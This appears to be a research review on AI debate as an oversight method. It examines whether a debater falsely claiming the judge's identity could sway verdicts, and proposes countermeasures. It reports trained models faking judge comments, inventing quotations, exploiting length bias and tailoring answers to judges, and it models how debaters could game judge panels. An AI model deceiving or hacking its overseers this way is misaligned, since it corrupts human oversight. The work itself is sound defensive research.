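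Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant argued against a mainstream judge who was right. This happened in 76 sessions, and the judge kept the right answer in only 39.5% of them. Sceptical judges in the same position kept it 60.9% of the time. A lone AI can therefore mislead people without claiming to share their identity. Adding an opponent seems to have helped, since mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

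Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancies.

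As in the comparison by Michael and colleagues, using a consultant that is wrong half the time probably makes debate look better than it is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, after telling them that it was usually right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This did not make them more accurate overall, although it helped when GPT-4's own answer was wrong. The judges in Rahman's two conditions may also have differed somewhat, since the reported averages of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates per person imply that about 68 people judged consultancies and about 51 judged debates.

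Judges' general views poorly predicted their answers on particular claims. Before the debates, sceptics were right almost as often as mainstream judges, perhaps because someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that cloth ones work less well. A debater that wanted to agree with a mainstream judge would often have had to guess which answer the judge favoured. But it could have claimed to believe in masks too without knowing the judge's answer, whichever answer it was defending.

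Rahman's team also tested AI judges given personas with different backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. This is encouraging, but it does not show that persona judges could resist a debater who posed as someone like them, because the experiment gave neither debater an identity to share. In other studies, persona judges have favoured speakers who resembled them.

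### Debaters that chose a side to suit the judge

Rahman's debaters had to argue assigned sides. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose a side after reading a description of the judge.

The researchers asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to take a position on 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model stayed consistent. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs. For each debate, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. When a model had put duty ahead of retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The researchers told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and let it choose which side to defend.

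All four models often gave up their own answer for the one the judge would presumably prefer. They rarely changed sides when the researchers asked the same question without describing the judge, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, while o3 and GPT-4o did so more often in debate.

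These models had no special training in winning debates, so a description of the judge and an instruction to persuade were enough to make them adapt. They changed which answer they defended but did not claim to be vindictive themselves. A debater that is assigned an answer cannot switch to another, and it is not known whether it would instead change how it presents itself.

The experiment also does not show whether adapting to the judge works, only that debaters will adapt. The debaters were trying to please a vindictive judge, but the model that decided the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never took on that persona and was instructed to remain objective. Carro and colleagues chose this design to keep the judge open to persuasion.

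The debaters won more often when they argued for their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge already agreed with them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged several debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues suggest that its prior beliefs strongly influenced these choices. Language models with similar training may hold similar moral views, so a debater who defended its own belief may often have been defending the judge's as well. If so, the result is better evidence that agreeing with the judge helps than that honesty does. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers could not check whether the judge was right.

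Their results also bear on when a debater might make an identity claim. In some debates the models took turns, so the second speaker had the last word. In five of the six pairings of models, the judge favoured the second speaker by more than chance would explain. A debater that spoke last could say "as a fellow nurse" when its opponent could no longer reply. Simultaneous final speeches would not prevent this, since neither side could answer the other's. The judge would need to disregard new claims in the last round, or the opponent would need a right of reply.

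### Human judges who started with mistaken beliefs

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment in which 507 people each judged a question with a known answer. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The researchers chose participants so that about half held a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again.

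Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028) among people who judged alone. It did not change significantly among those who questioned a single AI consultant (51.3% to 48.8%).

The headline gain of 16 points from debate is uncertain. The 507 people were split across five versions of the experiment, and the percentages imply that only 92 judged debates alone. Their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise could be a drift back towards chance. In a group that small, their final accuracy is also not reliably above 50%. Two other groups provide more evidence because they read a debate individually before discussing it. Reading it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% in the group that was about to talk with other people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the group that was about to talk with two AI systems. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%,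 so a gain of around 10 points is probably a better estimate.

Confident participants were more accurate here too. Among those who judged debates alone or before discussing them with others, 61.3% were right. Those who reported at least 85% confidence, little more than a quarter of the group, were right 75.0% of the time. An organiser could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking. But if identity claims made judges more confident without making them more accurate, the organiser would accept more wrong verdicts unchecked.

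The researchers did not tell the debaters what the judge believed, so the debaters could not tailor their arguments to a particular judge. The experiment is therefore evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs when the debaters don't know about them. It does not show whether debate would still do so if the debaters could exploit those beliefs. Withholding information about the judge may also be harder when she can ask questions, because her questions could reveal her job or her opinion.

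### Mixed results for AI judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges. The table shows results for some of the judges that weren't told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
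| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4B became much worse. One likely reason is that the larger models already knew most of the facts from training and so had little to learn from the debates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal similarly found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

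The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief, but allowed them to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief, however, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

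These results are much less encouraging than the 78.5% accuracy of Rahman's persona judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how far the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew. It is hard to say which study is more relevant to a model playing a nurse. Instructing a model to be a nurse gives a debater an identity to claim without specifying which answer about dressings the model should believe.

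### Panels of judges

One possible defence against a debater that exploits a particular judge is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining people's individual verdicts into group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

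The makeup of an AI judging panel mattered more than its size. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve any of the methods. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges with different underlying models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%. For seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. For three copies that had to reach a consensus, it fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, a statistically significant drop.

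Discussion seems to have hurt the identical judges because they gave in to the majority even when it was wrong. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels of three, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. The mixed panels differed in both their models and their personas, so it is unclear which difference helped.

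A mixed panel might also limit the effect of an identity claim, because "as a fellow nurse" can match only some of its members. If the judges voted separately, a nurse who fell for the claim could not pass her mistake on to the others. On a panel of only nurses, or of copies of one model, a single identity claim could sway everyone, and adding more judges of the same kind would not help. The experiment did not test this, because the debaters did not appeal to any panel member's identity.

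### A comparison that nobody has made

In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debaters knew about a fictional judge. In their 2026 experiment, the judges held the beliefs themselves, but the debaters did not know about those beliefs. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and did not vary how the debaters described themselves. None of the three studies had debaters claim to share the judge's identity, so they cannot show whether such a claim would change a verdict or whether an opponent could neutralise it.

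A direct test would need to combine features of all three. Nurses would judge debates about questions with known answers, and the debaters would know that the judge was a nurse. In randomly chosen debates, one side would add an identity claim to otherwise identical speeches. The claim would support the right answer in half of these debates, as the rhetorical treatments did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. A separate test could let the debaters write freely and count how often they made such claims.

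### What debaters learn when training rewards winning

None of the debaters in these three studies had been rewarded in training for winning debates. Two teams published results in 2026 on what models learn when an AI judge decides the reward.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which argued against the solution and earned a reward if the judge rejected it. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

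In the baseline, the judge accepted more and more solutions even after their accuracy had started to fall. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, but those answers would not be available for the questions that debate is meant for.

Without anyone telling it to, the baseline model learned a trick that resembles an identity claim. It inserted comments in its solutions written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In a related experiment with a weakened judge, the model wrote that the judge was convinced. This misstates who is speaking, but the model was posing as the judge rather than as a member of the judge's group.

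Kenton and colleagues did not see this behaviour in the model trained with debate. An opponent who can point out the trick may keep it from working, and one would hope the same is true when a debater says "as a fellow nurse". But the debate version also trained the model more slowly, with a learning rate a quarter as high and only half of each batch devoted to writing solutions. Some of the difference could therefore be a delay rather than a lasting benefit, although the researchers also observed the debating model late in training.

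Debate did not stop every kind of exploitation. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win on almost every problem by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words largely prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues think trained debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was criticising or falsely claimed that the other side had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed, even though it could see the solution. An invented quotation from a nurse would be harder to detect, because the evidence would lie outside the debate.

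Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton's team discusses, used a similar method with less success. Their debaters' mathematical solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and this exploitation worsened during training. Kenton's team thinks its own results may have been better partly because its models were more capable and its problems harder. In the Wells experiment, the starting model could already solve most of the problems, which left the critic fewer genuine errors to find.

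Telling debaters to behave honestly may not be enough. Under one set of instructions in Kenton's experiment, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. But it was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to attack correct ones too and behaved much like a critic with no such instruction. An instruction not to claim a false profession could fail in the same way if the claim won debates. The word limits, which the researchers enforced with a penalty, worked better.

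Nobody appears to have checked whether debaters trained to win claim to share the judge's identity. Kenton and colleagues examined what their models wrote, partly with automated methods, and the tricks they describe do not include such claims. Even if the models made none, that would be only weak evidence that training does not produce them, because a shared profession has little bearing on a mathematics problem and the judge was a language model with no profession to share. Training would be more likely to produce such claims if the debater argued about wound care before judges it knew to be nurses.

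## A worked debate in which one side claims the judge's identity

Nobody has measured how much "as a fellow nurse" would change a debate verdict, but a simple model can show how much harm an effect of a given size would do. The model uses the earlier example of a nurse judging a debate about wound dressings, and assumes that leaving a dressing in place for several days is correct. One debater honestly argues for this. The other argues for daily changes and falsely claims to be a nurse. The model's numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

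### Evidence and the identity bonus

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge picks the honest side. Zero means an even chance, and a positive value means the judge is more likely to pick the honest side.

log-odds of an honest win = prior + net evidence − identity bonus

The prior is the judge's leaning before she reads anything. The net evidence is how far the two sides' arguments together move her towards the right answer. The identity bonus is how far the claim to be a nurse moves her away from it without giving her a reason. The chance of an honest win is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

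In this example, the judge starts with a neutral prior of 0 and the net evidence is 0.85. If neither side claims an identity, the honest side wins 70% of the time, which is about how often Rahman and colleagues' human judges were right after a debate.

| Identity bonus | Log-odds | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 50% |

A bonus of 0.4 multiplies the dishonest side's odds by about 1.5. A bonus of 0.85 cancels the evidence, leaving the judge no more accurate than a coin toss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, raises the question of how gracefully debate fails when judges are imperfect. In the worked debate here, it fails gradually, and any bonus does some harm.

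Liu and colleagues analysed their detective debates with a model of the same form, so their results give a rough idea of how large the bonus could be. They found an average shift of 8.6 points, which equals about 0.35 in log-odds if judges would otherwise split evenly, with a confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.58. In the nurse's debate, a bonus of 0.35 gives the honest side 62%, while 0.12 gives it 68% and 0.58 gives it 57%. A bonus of 0.4 is therefore plausible for a rhetorical trick, though none of the tricks they studied was an identity claim.

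The same bonus does more harm when the arguments are closely matched. A bonus of 0.4 lowers the honest side's chance from 95% to 93% when the net evidence is 3, but from 50% to 40% when there is no net evidence. The judge's prior matters too. If the nurse starts out leaning towards daily changes, with a prior of −0.45, the honest side's chance after the evidence is 60% without the bonus, and a bonus of 0.4 lowers it to 50%.

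### When both debaters claim to be nurses

If both debaters falsely claim to be nurses and the judge gives each the same bonus, the bonuses cancel. The honest side again wins 70% of the time, so the verdict is as reliable as if neither had made the claim.

Each debater does better by claiming to be a nurse, whatever its opponent does. The honest side wins 78% of the time if it alone makes the claim, 70% if both do and 61% if only its opponent does. Training that rewards winning would therefore push both debaters to lie about being nurses.

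The bonuses do not cancel if one debater refuses to lie. A developer might train its model never to claim a human past, while the opposing model has had no such training. When the honest debater is the one that refuses, its win rate falls by 9 points. The harm arises because the debater that makes the claim is also the one defending the wrong answer. If a coin toss decided which debater made the claim, the honest side would win about 69% of the time on average, almost as often as with no claim.

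The judge may also expect nurses to prefer leaving dressings in place, because it is less work. A supposed nurse who argues for daily changes might then seem to be putting patients first and earn a bonus of 0.4, while one who argues for leaving dressings in place earns only 0.1. The honest side would win 63% of the time. But the judge might instead find the nurse who wants more work disloyal, as some readers may have done in the experiments by Petty and colleagues. The two bonuses would then be swapped, and the honest side would win 76% of the time.

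Finally, only one debater may know who the judge is. In most debate experiments both debaters see the same transcript, but a more capable model might infer from the judge's questions that she is a nurse when its opponent does not. If the honest debater wrongly guesses that she is a surgeon and claims to be one too, the judge might discount that debater by 0.2. Together with her bonus of 0.4 for the opponent that claims to be a nurse, this leaves the honest side with 56%.

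### If the claim makes the judge read more closely

So far the claim has worked as a shortcut, but it could instead change how carefully the nurse reads. To model this, we can treat the net evidence of 0.85 as the difference between 1.7 for the honest side's arguments and 0.85 for the dishonest side's. The dishonest debater again claims to be a nurse, but now gets no bonus for it.

| Effect of the claim on the judge's reading | Log-odds | Honest side wins |
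|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 − 0.85 = 0.85 | 70% |
| She examines the dishonest case closely, and it loses half its force | 1.7 − 0.425 = 1.275 | 78% |
| She neglects the honest case, and it loses half its force | 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 | 50% |
| Both | 0.85 − 0.425 = 0.425 | 60% |

Closer reading helps the honest side if the dishonest case is weak and the judge still weighs the honest case on its merits. The first study by Mackie's team suggests that she might not do so, since even strong arguments from an out-group speaker failed to persuade students. The last row would then apply, and the honest side would do worse than if nobody had mentioned nursing. The second row also assumes that close reading exposes the flaws in the dishonest case. If that case contains a misleading argument whose flaw is hard to spot, closer reading could hurt the honest side.

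### Three judges instead of one

Suppose three judges vote separately and the majority decides. If each judge independently picks the honest side with probability p, the majority picks it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

| Panel | Each judge's chance of picking the honest side | Majority picks the honest side |
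|---|---|---|
| Nobody claims an identity | 70%, 70%, 70% | 78% |
| Three nurses, and the dishonest side claims to be a nurse | 61%, 61%, 61% | 66% |
| One nurse and two judges who discount the supposed nurse by 0.4 | 61%, 78%, 78% | 82% |

On the mixed panel, the claim backfires only if the other two judges hold it against the speaker. The honest side then does better than if nobody had made the claim. If the two judges ignore it, the majority is right 75% of the time, slightly less often than with no claim. The 75% figure is the safer one to assume, because a doctor or a patient might also respect a nurse's experience with wounds.

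A debater who knows who is on the panel can choose which identity to claim. With two doctors and a nurse, it would claim to be a doctor. If each doctor gives it a bonus of 0.4 and the nurse discounts it by 0.4, the honest side wins 74% of the time. The debater could instead say "as someone who works in a hospital", which is true of all three judges. If each judge responds to that as the nurse does to "as a fellow nurse", the honest side wins 66% of the time, the same as with a panel of three nurses. Choosing judges from different professions offers little protection if the debater can find a broader group that they all belong to.

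A panel doesn't help either when the bonus exceeds the evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that when independent voters are equally likely to be right, majority voting raises accuracy if each is right more than half the time and lowers it if each is right less than half the time. With a bonus of 1.25, each nurse would pick the honest side 40% of the time, and a majority of three nurses would pick it only 35% of the time.

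### Judges who make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the judges err independently once they have heard the claim. Real judges read the same speeches, so a misleading argument that fools one is likely to fool the others. Suppose that half of all debates are easy, with each judge right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each judge right 50% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right 74% of the time instead of 78%. A correlation of only about 0.19 between any two judges' errors therefore removes more than half of the panel's advantage over a single judge.

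*SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here K is the number of judges, ε is how often each one is wrong and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three judges have a third of the variance of one when ρ is 0, but adding judges doesn't reduce the variance when ρ is 1.

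The measured results were close to that second case. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. If three judges as good as the best one had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Human judges' errors may not be independent either. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate and group votes 62.5%, whereas a majority of three independent judges of that accuracy would be right about 67% of the time. The sample was too small to show that the shortfall from 67% is real.

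Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) treat the general problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a large question into smaller ones, and the judge rules only on the small questions they dispute. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and they argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve a bias that the judges share, and that a larger jury will not help. The model's results match both claims. Three nurses who share a bonus of 0.4 do much worse than three who don't, and a mixed panel recovers most or all of the loss.

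Voudouris's team leaves open how to weigh judges' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate and whether to mix people with AI systems. It also argues that a jury should hold up not just on average but in the worst case, against any claim a debater could steer it towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the average case, because their debaters defended assigned statements. For identity claims, the worst case is a debater who studies the panel and claims to belong to the group that most of its members share. An organiser who tests a mixed panel only against a debater who says "as a fellow nurse" would overestimate how safe the panel is.

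A panel also takes up more human time than a single judge. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and throughput, and biased and context-sensitive judgement. Using three nurses to correct for one nurse's bias reduces the problem of biased judgement but puts more demand on limited human attention.

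Another approach is to make the debate tolerate some wrong answers from judges. In a protocol from *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a debater called Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human answers on a small fraction ε of questions, so Alice can win only if her argument survives errors on any small set of questions he might choose. This suits errors that are rare and whose locations are unknown. But an identity bonus could tilt every close question that the same nurse judges, which may be far more than a fraction ε of the questions. The post's hope is that designers can deal with errors in known places by other means. A false claim to be a nurse is easy to anticipate, so a rule against it is one such means.

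### Rules an organiser could adopt

Five rules could reduce or remove the identity bonus. Each of them works on some kinds of identity appeal and not on others.

| Rule | Appeals it stops | Legitimate information it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the judge's identity from the debaters | Any appeal to a group that the debaters cannot guess | Explanations suited to the judge's work and knowledge |
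| Bar first-person identity claims | Identity claims | Almost none if both debaters are AI systems |
| Let the opponent challenge claims | False identity claims and invented endorsements | None, though the reply uses up words |
| Rewrite both sides in a common style | Identity signals | Technical or practical detail that the rewriting loses |
| Disclose that the debaters are AI systems | Belief in a claim to be human | None, though it may lower trust in accurate statements |

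The rules allow debaters to quote genuine endorsements from the judge's group, though a debater who doesn't know the group may not know whom to quote. Allowing these endorsements is mostly a strength, provided the organiser checks that quotations are accurate and fair.

The case for withholding the judge's identity rests on two experiments by Carro's team. Debaters who had a description of the judge often changed sides to suit the judge, and debate corrected some mistaken beliefs when the debaters knew nothing about the judge. The team did not compare the two conditions directly, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Withholding the judge's identity also conflicts with a recommendation by Michael and colleagues that judges be able to question the debaters and ask for clarification, since a judge's questions may reveal who she is. Even without questions, a debater could guess that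 someone judging a debate about wounds works in health care.

Barring first-person claims is simpler, because an AI debater that says "as a nurse, I" is never telling the truth. How the organiser enforces the ban matters more than the ban itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a model trained without an opponent learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or a critic, even though the judge had been told to ignore persuasive language. Michael and colleagues suggest letting judges warn debaters that they will penalise lies as heavily as possible, but a judge can only penalise a lie that she notices. Having software delete such claims before the judge reads them would be safer, though it could easily miss "those of us who work nights", which implies the same thing. If the debaters are people, the ban would also stop real nurses from saying that they are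 nurses.

The same instructions contain a stricter rule that would suit testimony. The judge must mark a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result from elsewhere without proving it. A wound-care version might tell the nurse to give no weight to any observation she cannot trace to a published source. She would then disregard "I have seen what daily changes do to new skin", whether or not she believed that a nurse had written it.

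There is more evidence for letting the opponent challenge a claim, though it is all indirect. After participants had given a verdict, Liu and colleagues asked them which side had seemed biased. Those who correctly named the treated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014). Only 30% named it correctly, so an opponent who points out the trick might help the rest. But people who had already rejected a side may just have been more willing to call it biased.

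*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, on code and logic problems, a critic more accurate than the judge helped only if the judge treated its speeches as claims to check. In the two pairings of models where debate did not help, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken and took its disagreement as testimony. This suggests that the reply "that debater is an AI system and has never worked on a ward" should work well, because the nurse can check it against the rules of the debate. One reply may also be enough, since a single independent critique provided most of the benefit in the paper and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

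A reply may still not undo the impression left by an early claim. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants chose the treated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second (p = .004). But the study used only four stories, so the suspects accused by the first speaker may just have looked guiltier.

Rewriting both sides in a common style has the least support. Most of Liu and colleagues' treatments changed a speech's wording but not its evidence, and together the treatments shifted verdicts. This is loosely relevant, because if adding a style can sway a judge, removing style differences might prevent that. However, their estimate for professional jargon was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 gained nothing overall from writing like a member of the reader's party. The rewriting model could also introduce errors or make one side's case clearer than the other's.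 Leaving quotations untouched and letting each debater correct the new version would reduce these risks but take more time.

AI disclosure is easy to combine with the other rules and contradicts any claim to be a human nurse. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that a debater's bribe or threat can work even if the debater could never carry it out, as long as the judge thinks it could. An invented career also depends on the judge's belief, which disclosure should remove. It is unknown whether this reduces the bonus from 0.4 to zero, because the labelling experiments did not test identity claims. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier research, consider AI labels and general warnings insufficient to help people tell persuasive presentation from sound reasoning.

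An organiser can also change what the judge does. The identity-blind instruction, for example, reduced favouritism in GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges, before deciding, complete a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and each side's replies. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This does not show that a checklist would help, because those who focused on physical evidence may have been better detectives anyway.

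Any test of these rules should let the debaters adapt to them. A ban on "as a nurse, I" might look successful in an experiment with fixed speeches, then fail once debaters learn to imply the same identity by complaining about twelve-hour shifts. UK AISI, the government institute that published the protocol with Alice and Bob, wants researchers to test debate protocols on people. It cites earlier OpenAI studies in which malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language.
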